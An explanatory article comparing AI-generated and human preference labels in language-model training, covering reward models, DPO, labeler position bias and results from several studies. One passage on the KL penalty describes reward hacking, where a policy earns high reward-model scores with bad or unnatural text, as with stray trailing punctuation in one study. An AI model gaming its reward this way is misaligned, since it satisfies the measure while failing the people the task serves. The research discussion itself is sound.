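# AI feedback and human feedback in preference training: what the comparisons show

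## How preference training works with human labels and with AI labels

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which the model learns from judgments about which of two answers to a prompt is better. In earlier stages, the model learns to continue text and then to imitate example answers. One weakness of imitation, noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), is that its training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms. Comparisons can capture that distinction, and people can often recognize the better of two answers even when they could not have written a good one.

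The judge can be a person or another language model. Training on people's choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and training on the choices of a model, the AI labeler, is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Human labels are expensive. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook current to 2026, puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. It adds that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Researchers who compare the two by the quality of the resulting model disagree. Some find that AI labels do as well, others attribute the apparent gains from AI feedback to a stronger model used elsewhere in the pipeline, and others find that human labels remain better on some tasks. Much of the disagreement stems from details of the procedure.

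The method developed through work on summarizing Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI hired labelers to compare summaries written by several models and by the posters themselves, and released 64,832 comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to open-ended conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. On the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. On the "red-team" task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, so developers training for harmlessness treat the other reply as the preferred one. The base collection holds 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-team comparisons, and later rounds added almost only helpfulness data. Eight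 months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) became the first paper to use AI preference labels for harmlessness, with 182,831 of them alongside 135,296 human labels for helpfulness.

### From one prompt to a trained policy

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the task is to summarize a Reddit post. The writer of the post has bought a friend's used computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr. The writer's mother is furious, demands that the writer return the computer, and claims that purchases above 2,000 kr are illegal without her knowledge.

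In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take prompts $x$ with example answers $y$ and adjust the model to lower $-\log p(y \mid x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example. For Reddit posts, the examples are the posters' own summaries. Lee and colleagues' SFT model summarized the computer post in one line, which said that the writer bought a gaming computer without telling mom, who is mad and wants it returned. The summary is accurate but omits the money and the legal claim.

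The SFT model picks each word partly at random, so two runs on the same post give two different summaries. Suppose summary A mentions the prices and summary B does not. A labeler reads the post and picks A. The result is a preference pair, which consists of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. The label records only that the labeler preferred A to B, so A may still be a poor summary. Lambert recommends collecting pairs from the model in training or a closely related one, because models write differently and labels on a very different model's answers help less.

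Training will produce far more answers than anyone can label. Developers therefore fit a reward model, usually the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired choices, links scores to choices:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, it predicts that labelers choose A with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Fitting the model means minimizing

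$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log\sigma(\Delta_i)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $N$ for the number of labeled pairs and $\Delta_i$ for the gap in pair $i$: the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. The pair above contributes $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. Had the labeler chosen B, it would have contributed 1.31, and the next update would have moved B's score up and A's down. Only the difference between scores counts. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, so Stiennon and colleagues were free to shift theirs until the posters' own summaries averaged zero.

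In the last step the policy, which is the model in training, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

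Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and over the policy's answers to them, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the same probability under the unchanged SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. At $\beta = 0.05$, a summary that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model loses $0.05 \times \log 10 \approx 0.12$ from its reward.

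According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its text close to the reward model's training data. Once the policy's answers move away from that data, the reward model's scores become unreliable, and researchers call the model stale. A policy can even earn high scores with bad or unnatural text, which is known as reward hacking. Lee and colleagues suspected mild reward hacking in their summaries, which often ended in stray periods and spaces, and they removed these before anyone rated the summaries. Their objective also multiplies the reward by $1-\beta$, which only changes the scale, so their $\beta$ of 0.05 corresponds to about 0.053 in the formula above.

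After training, the policies wrote fuller summaries of the computer post, and both summaries end by asking who is right. The summary from the policy trained with human labels gives both prices and reports the mother's 2,000 kr rule. The summary from the policy trained with AI labels mentions that some of the money came from a card the family shares, but it gives the computer's price as 7,000 kr, which includes the monitor.

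### Training without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution. For any reward $r$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum in practice. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

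$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_{w,i} - \beta\log\rho_{l,i}\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

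The one new symbol, $\rho$, is the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the SFT model; $\rho_{w,i}$ is that ratio for the preferred answer of pair $i$ and $\rho_{l,i}$ for the rejected one. At the start the policy equals the SFT model, so both ratios are 1 and every pair contributes $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ to the loss. Training lowers the loss by increasing the preferred answer's ratio relative to the rejected answer's. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order; in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without that weighting could make the model's output degenerate. The penalty for drifting from the SFT model remains, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the reference model, which here is the SFT model in the denominators.

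Studies that use different training algorithms are harder to compare. DPO in this basic form learns only from answers in a fixed set of pairs, while in reinforcement learning the policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning, while Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used DPO in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. If their findings seem to conflict, the difference may not be due to the labels.

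### How an AI labeler produces a label

An AI labeler receives the same material as a human one. Lee and colleagues' prompt contained an instruction, optional worked examples, the post and its two summaries, and a closing line, "Preferred Summary=". The short version of the instruction tells the model to act as an expert rater and answer 1 or 2. A longer version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a guide for human raters would. In some versions, the labeler first writes out its reasoning, which then becomes part of the prompt for the final choice.

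Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Lee and colleagues read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" after the closing line and divide each by their sum. The result is a soft label, a split such as 75 to 25, where a human choice gives a hard label of 1 or 0. They then repeat the query with the two summaries in the opposite order and average the results. With invented numbers:

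| Order of the summaries | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B first, A second | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average | | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In the first row, A's share is $0.54/(0.54+0.18) = 0.75$. In the second row, where A is shown second, its share is $0.36/(0.44+0.36) = 0.45$. This labeler favors whichever summary comes first, so with a single query the winner would have depended on the order. Averaging the two shares gives 0.60, a modest lead for A.

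Lee and colleagues found this kind of position bias in all three sizes they tested of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model family that newer models have since replaced. On Reddit summaries, the large model chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, the small model on 21% and the extra-small model on 56%. In these cases, the large model nearly always chose the first position, while the two smaller models chose the second. Averaging the labels from the two orders pulls the result toward an even split, so a pair the labeler could not really tell apart has less influence on training, but it does not correct the judgment.

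The reward model can learn from the split directly. Writing $d$ for A's score minus B's, the loss for the pair becomes

$$-\big[\,0.6\,\log\sigma(d) + 0.4\,\log\sigma(-d)\,\big]$$

which is lowest at $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, a gap of about 0.41. With a hard label for A, the second term vanishes, the Bradley-Terry loss returns, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A reward model that learns from an AI labeler's preferences in this way is a distilled reward model. (Some experiments leave it out and have a prompted model score each answer during training, which is called a direct judge reward.)

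In their work on harmlessness, Bai and colleagues reported much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. They suspected this was because the labeler's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they roughly matched how often it was right. When the labeler wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated, and the trained models gave more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best. These findings were qualitative impressions of the models' behavior, reported without a table of scores.

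The human labels in the two datasets do not reflect degrees of preference when used in training. Anthropic's crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. A study that compares soft AI labels with these human labels therefore changes both the label's form and its source.

### What the experiments measure

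The simplest measure concerns the labels and needs no trained policy. Labeler agreement is the share of pairs on which the AI labeler chooses the answer that the human annotator chose. Lee and colleagues first round each soft label to a hard one, so a split of 51 to 49 counts the same as 99 to 1:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_j P^{AI}_{i,j} = p^{H}_i\big]$$

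Here $N$ is again the number of pairs, $P^{AI}_{i,j}$ is the share that the AI labeler gives to answer $j$ of pair $i$, and $p^H_i$ is the human's choice. The bracket equals 1 when the AI labeler's preferred answer matches the human's choice and 0 otherwise. People disagree among themselves, so it makes little sense to aim for a perfect score. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of Reddit pairs, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. In the Anthropic dialogue data, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63%.

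A trained model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer its answer to another model's, and 50% means a tie. Anthropic's papers convert win rates into Elo scores, the scale used for chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Answer length can distort win rates. Stiennon and colleagues' trained models wrote longer summaries than the posters had, and correcting for length lowered the preference for them by about 5%.

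For harmless dialogue, Lee and colleagues switched from ranking replies to measuring the harmless rate, because many pairs of replies were equally safe and hard to rank. Raters judged each answer on its own, and the harmless rate is the share of a model's answers they called harmless. It doesn't measure whether answers are useful, so a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 100%.

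### Where a stronger model can enter

A strong model can write the example answers for SFT, write the answers in the candidate pairs, supply the labels, or evaluate the final policies. Sharma and colleagues call it the teacher when it writes examples, the critic when it labels and the evaluator when it judges the result. Their experiments and the Google study fill these places very differently:

| Place | Lee and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Sharma and colleagues, instruction following |
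|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Reddit users | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude |
| Candidate pairs | An existing dataset, the same pairs for both kinds of label | One answer from the teacher, one from the SFT model |
| Labels | People, or PaLM 2 Large | GPT-4 or Claude |
| Evaluation | People | The same model that labeled |

A strong model can raise the final score at several points in training and evaluation. A stronger teacher improves the SFT model before preference training begins. If a strong model's answers are among the candidate pairs and usually win, preference training teaches the policy to write like that model, which is close to imitation. If one model both labels and evaluates, the policy is trained on the preferences of the model that later scores it. Sharma and colleagues deliberately chose the last two arrangements to test AI feedback under the most favorable conditions. They used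 no human labels and tested whether AI feedback adds anything beyond imitation of a good teacher.

A clean comparison of human and AI labels changes only the labels and keeps the example answers, the pairs and the evaluation the same. Lee and colleagues come close, but their comparison departs from this in two ways besides the soft labels. First, for summaries, they trained the AI-label reward model starting from the SFT model and the human-label one starting from plain PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Each starting point was the better of the two for its kind of label, by about one percentage point of accuracy or less on held-out human preferences, so this difference probably matters little. Second, they chose among four candidate versions of each trained policy by having a language model judge their answers against the SFT model's and by reading a dozen examples themselves. The effect of this is harder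 to estimate. People gave the final ratings, but the language model's judgments had helped determine which policies they saw. If those judgments resembled the AI labeler's, the choice of versions could have made one kind of label look better.

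## The case that AI labels train models as well as human labels

The evidence that AI labels train models as well as human labels comes mainly from one study, which Lee and colleagues at Google released in 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They trained one policy on each kind of label and had people judge the results. The two policies performed about equally well on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue, and the policy trained with AI labels did better on harmless dialogue. Anthropic's earlier *Constitutional AI* used both kinds of label but did not compare them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review of the field, still cites Lee and colleagues' study as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback.

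Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling one pair of summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4, at 2023 prices, and $0.67 with human annotators. If AI and human labels train equally good models, a developer has little reason to pay people for this work.

### The Google experiment

The policy was PaLM 2 Extra-Small and the labeler was PaLM 2 Large, the smallest and largest of the three sizes in the study. For dialogue, Lee and colleagues skipped separate SFT on example answers and started from a version of the model that already followed instructions, which also served as the SFT baseline. The labeler had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. A labeler trained with RLHF would have passed on human preferences indirectly, which would have made the comparison between AI and human labels less clear.

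Lee and colleagues took pairs that already had human labels and had PaLM 2 Large label them all again. The summary pairs, about 92,000 in the version they used, came from OpenAI's collection, and the dialogue pairs came from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's base collection. The answers came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so both reward models had the same handicap of learning from text that the PaLM 2 policy had not written.

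Human labels played a small part in choosing the AI labeler's prompt. Lee and colleagues tried about a dozen prompts on samples of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task and kept the one that led the labeler to agree most often with human annotators. For both summaries and helpful dialogue, agreement was highest when the labeler was asked to write out its reasoning, with detailed instructions for summaries and short ones for dialogue. A developer with no human labels would have to choose the prompt some other way, but the loss would probably be modest, since the best prompts improved agreement over the plainest one by only 1.9 points on summaries and 1.3 on dialogue.

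Lee and colleagues then trained both policies with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992 that is simpler than the more common PPO. Their version adds a value model, which predicts from the unfinished text how the reward model will score the finished answer. The loss for one answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{PG}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x, a_{<t})\,\big(R - V(x,a_{<t})\big)$$

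where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $a_{<t}$ is the text before it, $R$ is the final reward and $V$ is the value model's prediction. Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 partway through a summary and the finished summary scores 0.9. The bracket is then 0.4, and the update makes the next token more probable. If the summary scores only 0.2, the bracket is −0.3 and the update makes that token less probable. The value model learns at the same time by minimizing the squared difference between $R$ and $V$. Subtracting the prediction means that an answer gains probability only if it turns out better than expected, which makes the updates less erratic. The penalty for drifting from the SFT model applied as well. Both policies trained for eight passes over the prompts, with the same batch size and learning rate.

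For the final evaluation, people saw a post or conversation with answers from several policies and ranked the answers from best to worst, and Lee and colleagues computed win rates from these rankings. Raters could not declare a tie, so a rater who saw no difference between two answers still had to rank one above the other, and such choices pull a win rate toward 50%. For example, if raters cannot tell two policies' answers apart on 40% of posts and prefer one policy's answer 60% of the time on the rest, that policy's overall win rate is 56%.

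Three raters judged each set of answers. Lee and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's $W$, which equals 1 when all raters produce the same ranking, and report values between 0.6 and 0.7. With three raters, that corresponds to an average correlation of 0.40 to 0.55 between two raters' rankings. The raters clearly responded to something in the answers, but their individual judgments varied a good deal.

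### Win rates and answer length

The results for the two tasks, with and without a correction for answer length, were as follows:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

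Before the correction, the two policies' win rates over SFT did not differ significantly on either task, and neither head-to-head result differed significantly from 50%. Raters also preferred the policies' summaries to the Reddit posters' own, 79% of the time for the policy trained with AI labels and 80% for the one trained with human labels.

Policies with similar win rates can have different strengths. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details. In one case it gave the writer's age as 20, though the post did not mention it. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that the writer had not asked. The researchers then had annotators compare 70 examples on accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy had written each summary, and found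 no significant difference, though a sample that small could only have revealed a large one.

The length correction changes the picture for summaries more than for dialogue. Summaries averaged 164 characters with AI labels, 161 with human labels and 132 from the SFT model. Raters may favor a longer answer simply because it is longer, so Lee and colleagues estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length. They fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

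$$p(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(a + b\,\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of policy A's answer divided by the length of policy B's, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted parameters. The corrected win rate is the prediction at $\ell = 1$. Lee and colleagues do not publish $a$ and $b$, but values of −1.84 and 2.2 would roughly reproduce their result for AI labels. With these values, the formula gives 71% at $\ell = 1.24$, the ratio of the average lengths, and 59% at $\ell = 1$.

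Correcting for length lowered the win rate against SFT on summaries from 71% to 59% for the policy trained on AI labels, and from 73% to 61% for the one trained on human labels. For both policies, more than half of the apparent gain from preference training on this task was therefore associated with longer summaries. The correction may remove too much, though, because the regression does not distinguish useful detail from padding. A summary that includes the price of the computer is longer than one that leaves it out, and may be better because it includes the price. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect and suggest that training the policies to write answers of similar length would be sounder.

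The corrected head-to-head figure of 47% on summaries slightly favors human labels, and the form of the length correction could account for some or all of that gap. The two policies' summaries differed in average length by only 2%, yet the correction moved the result by three points. A similar shift can appear between two equally good policies, A and B, if A's summary is 1.5 times as long as B's on half of the posts, B's is 1.5 times as long as A's on the other half, and raters choose the longer one 65% of the time. A's win rate at equal length should be 50%, but the fitted curve puts it at about 47% because the two length ratios, 1.5 and 0.67, are not equally far from 1. A regression on the logarithm of the ratio would have given 50%. The same distortion affects both comparisons with SFT, so it should largely cancel when their results are compared, which makes the corrected 59% and 61% the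 better guide.

### Whether the results show equality

Lee and colleagues conclude that AI and human labels perform comparably. Their significance tests support a weaker statement, which is that the data do not establish a difference. A small experiment can fail to find a difference that exists. The usual 95% interval around a win rate $p$ from $n$ independent comparisons is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

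If 600 comparisons give a result of 50%, the interval runs from 46% to 54%. Narrowing it to plus or minus 2 points takes about 2,400 comparisons, and plus or minus 1 point takes about 9,600, because halving the width requires four times as much data. These sample sizes are illustrative. Lee and colleagues report about 2,000 rated sets of answers across all their experiments but do not say how many went into each comparison.

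Three raters per set give more information than one, but less than three times as much, because raters of the same answers tend to agree. If the correlation between raters is 0.5, three ratings are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Six hundred posts would then count as 900 comparisons, and the interval would shrink from ±4 points to about ±3.3.

If the policy trained on AI labels truly won only 47% of comparisons against the one trained on human labels, a test with 600 comparisons would miss the difference about two times in three. The separate win rates over SFT give a less precise comparison. They are 71% for AI labels and 73% for human labels. With 600 comparisons each, and treating the two sets as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 points in favor of human labels to 3 points in favor of AI labels. The true interval could be somewhat narrower because raters ranked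 the policies' answers to the same posts.

Showing that two policies are equal requires a different test from showing that they differ. Researchers first choose the largest difference they would ignore, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The standard version uses a 90% interval. For 600 comparisons and a 50% win rate, that interval runs from about 46.6% to 53.4%, which would be enough to call the two summary policies equal to within 5 points, but not to within 3. On dialogue, where the policy trained on AI labels won 52% of comparisons, the interval would run from 48.6% to 55.4%. That would rule out AI labels being more than 5 points worse, but they could still be slightly more than 5 points better. Lee and colleagues did not set such a margin.

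Win rates in the same paper vary between rounds of rating. In an experiment on labeling prompts, a policy trained with the same prompt as the main summarization policy beat SFT 67% of the time, compared with 71% in the main comparison. After length correction, the figures were 63% and 59%. The policy trained on human labels beat SFT 74% of the time in another experiment and 73% in the main comparison, or 67% and 61% after length correction. Shifts of 4 to 6 points between measurements of apparently equivalent policies make a 2-point gap hard to interpret in either direction.

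A tie is also informative only where the labels affect the policy. On summaries and helpful dialogue, policies trained on either kind of label clearly outperformed SFT, so the experiment could in principle have exposed a bad set of labels. Lee and colleagues also tried a third dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, where neither policy improved meaningfully on SFT once they had corrected for length. They mention this in one sentence, without figures. A tie there would not have shown whether the labels were equally good, but the failure limits the parity result to two tasks on which preference training worked.

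Some features of the design could have made the policies more alike than the labels were. Both policies and both reward models were very small, and a small reward model may fail to learn the finer distinctions in either set of labels. The reward models trained on human labels were more accurate on held-out human preferences, but this advantage did not show up in the raters' judgments of the policies. Using a language model to help choose the final policies may also have made them more alike, since applying the same selection criteria to both sets of candidates tends to favor similar versions. The different starting points of the two summarization reward models probably matter less.

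The human labels in the comparison also came from particular people. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with researchers much less often than OpenAI's labelers did, so matching the crowdworkers is a less demanding standard. Lee and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to experts. They write that labels from carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

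Even with these reservations, the head-to-head results of 50% and 52% rule out the possibility that labels from PaLM 2 Large were much worse than human labels on the two tasks. The experiment was too small to show whether there is a difference of two or three points.

### Later studies that relabeled human preference data

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the Google design with a current model as the labeler and people as the raters. A few studies have relabeled the same or similar data with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and trained policies on both sets of labels.

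The closest comparison is in *RLTHF* (2025), by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft. They were testing a method in which people correct only the labels that an AI labeler is most likely to have got wrong, and for comparison they trained some policies on human labels alone and others on AI labels alone. GPT-4o relabeled the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, with the helpfulness and red-team parts of the latter combined. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with DPO, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each policy with the SFT model on about 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

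| Labels used for DPO | Win rate over SFT, summaries | Win rate over SFT, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 59.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o labels | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| Human labels after automatic correction | 60.2% | 55.7% |

Xu and colleagues call the last row "Human" in their main results, but the labels behind it were partly changed by a model. They trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label that it contradicted, which came to 20% of the summary labels and 25% of the dialogue labels. GPT-4o falls behind these corrected labels by 6.5 points on dialogue. It falls behind the original human labels by only 1.8 points on dialogue and 0.2 on summaries. With 4,000 prompts, the 95% interval is about ±1.5 points for each win rate and about ±2.2 points for the difference between two of them, if the comparisons are independent, so neither gap with the original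 labels is clearly distinguishable from zero.

The summarization result usefully confirms Google's with a different labeler, policy and training algorithm. Policies trained on human and AI labels both clearly beat the SFT model, by almost the same margin. The dialogue result is weaker evidence for parity, because neither the human nor the GPT-4o labels produced a policy clearly better than the SFT model. The corrected labels did produce one, so the setup could detect better labels, which suggests that both original sets were poor. The dialogue SFT model had also learned to imitate replies that people preferred, so human judgments had shaped the policy before DPO began. Claude judged the outputs, so human raters might not have found the same tie.

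*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, reports results less favorable to AI labels. One method has GPT-4o score both answers in a pair from 1 to 10 and flips the human label if the rejected answer scores higher. A human label that GPT-4o does not confirm is kept only when the scores tie, so the method comes close to relabeling the whole dataset. Prices have fallen far since the Google estimate. Scoring 160,000 pairs of Anthropic dialogue cost about $350, or a fifth of a cent per pair, although GPT-4o judged each pair only once.

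Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the original labels and on GPT-4o's labels, then scored the resulting policies' answers with a separate reward model. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the average score was 6.00 with the original labels and 5.77 with GPT-4o's. On HelpSteer2, a smaller dataset for which crowdworkers compared answers on a seven-option scale, it fell from 6.51 to 5.30. Two other reward models also gave lower scores to the policies trained on GPT-4o's labels. When GPT-4o was the judge, the policies trained on its labels won or tied 57% of comparisons on Anthropic's data and 51.5% on HelpSteer2. Those percentages include ties, come from only 200 prompts each, and are based on the preferences of the same model that supplied the labels.

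The large drop on HelpSteer2 is not specific evidence of bad judgment by GPT-4o. Yeh and Li tested four other ways of flipping labels on that dataset, based on reward models or simple measures of the text, and all four scored between 5.2 and 5.5. They inspected the pairs that a committee of reward models had marked as unreliable and found that many had vague prompts with generic or invented answers, which flipping the label does not fix. In Anthropic's data, they found pairs in which both replies suggested harmful behavior, so GPT-4o's forced choice was nearly random. Flipping a label also changed both the answer the model imitated and the one DPO rewarded, because the SFT stage used the preferred answer from each pair. Part of the lower score may therefore come from imitation.

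The training algorithm can change which labels produce the better policy. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaces the prompted labeler with a probe, a small trained classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The researchers used the probe to relabel Anthropic's dialogue data, and a small group of human judges compared the resulting policies with ones trained on 50,000 original labels. With IPO, a relative of DPO, the judges preferred the policy trained on the probe's labels in 76.2% of comparisons. With DPO, that policy trailed the one trained on the original labels. The researchers attribute the difference to DPO's greater sensitivity to label errors. If that explanation is right, a tie between human and AI labels under one algorithm may not hold under another.

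Some recent work assumes that AI labels are worse than human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI labeler as biased whenever its probability of preferring an answer differs from the human probability. This definition treats human preferences as correct, so an AI labeler can at best equal them. In the Google experiment, either kind of label could come out ahead, because new raters judged the trained models' answers without reference to the original labels.

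## The case that the gains come from a stronger teacher

In the Google experiment, both policies learned from the same answers and only the labels differed. In 2023, developers of open models instead trained a base model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then had the stronger GPT-4 label preference pairs for a second round of training. The resulting policies clearly beat the first-round (SFT) models, and the improvement was credited to AI feedback. Sharma and colleagues, at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute, pointed out that GPT-4 was used only in the second round, so much of the improvement could have come from switching to a better model. They tested this by having GPT-4 write the example answers as well.

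The argument is about whether a developer should use a strong model to write answers for training or to choose between answers. If imitating GPT-4's answers works as well as learning from its choices, the preference stage may waste computation, since the critic has to read the prompt and two answers for every label. This does not imply that AI labels are worse than human labels.

### Learning from the critic's answers or from its choices

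The prompts came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Sharma and colleagues kept the single-turn conversations, which gave them about 46,000 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5. They then had 2023 versions of GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts, producing three sets of example answers that differed only in the teacher. The policies started from open base models in the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

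Each AI-feedback run began with SFT on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts, or about 4,600. For each of the remaining prompts, roughly 41,400, the researchers paired the teacher's answer with one from the new SFT model and asked a critic, GPT-4 or Claude, to choose the better one. They then trained the SFT model on these pairs with DPO ($\beta = 0.05$). They kept the SFT share small because, in a trial with Llama 7B, SFT on all the prompts was only slightly better than SFT on a tenth of them. They trained the SFT-only comparison models on all the prompts.

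They scored the policies with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each policy's answers to 805 instructions with those from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The critic also served as the judge.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, AI feedback produced large gains for most base models, often more than 10 points over supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The exception was Llama 7B, which gained little from GPT-4's feedback. The researchers then dropped preference training and fine-tuned the base models on answers to all the prompts from the critic, the model that had given the feedback. For every base model, this SFT matched or beat training with AI feedback, whether the critic was GPT-4 or Claude.

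Finally, they used one model as both teacher and critic. The better example answers raised the SFT starting point considerably, and SFT followed by AI feedback did little or no better than using all the prompts for SFT. With Claude in both roles, Llama 7B did worse after AI feedback than after SFT alone.

With 805 instructions, the 95% interval for the difference between two policies is about ±4 to 5 points if the comparisons are independent. The 10-point gains are well outside that range, but where the reported result is "little or no improvement", there could still be a gain of two or three points.

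Using GPT-4 both to write one answer in each pair and to label the pairs also limited how much information the labels could add. If GPT-4 nearly always preferred its own answer to one from the much weaker SFT model, the researchers could have predicted almost every label. They had tried the more usual arrangement, in which both answers come from the SFT model, but the resulting policies were worse.

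### Two attempts to explain the result

Llama 7B's small gain had two possible causes. Its own answers might have made poor training pairs, or the model might have been unable to learn much from any pairs. Sharma and colleagues separated these by swapping the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, both fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers. The win rates after DPO were:

| Policy | Trained on Llama 7B's pairs | Trained on Mistral 7B's pairs |
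|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Swapping the pairs changed each policy's win rate by 2.6 points, which is within sampling error. The gap between the two policies was 23.5 points with either set of pairs. The researchers conclude that the base model matters more than the source of the sampled answers, and they suggest that Llama's internal representations limited what it could learn from DPO. The table supports the first claim better than the second. It gives final win rates, so the 23.5 points include whatever lead Mistral had after SFT. If the researchers built these pairs as in the main experiments, GPT-3.5's answer appeared in both datasets, so the swap replaced only half of each pair.

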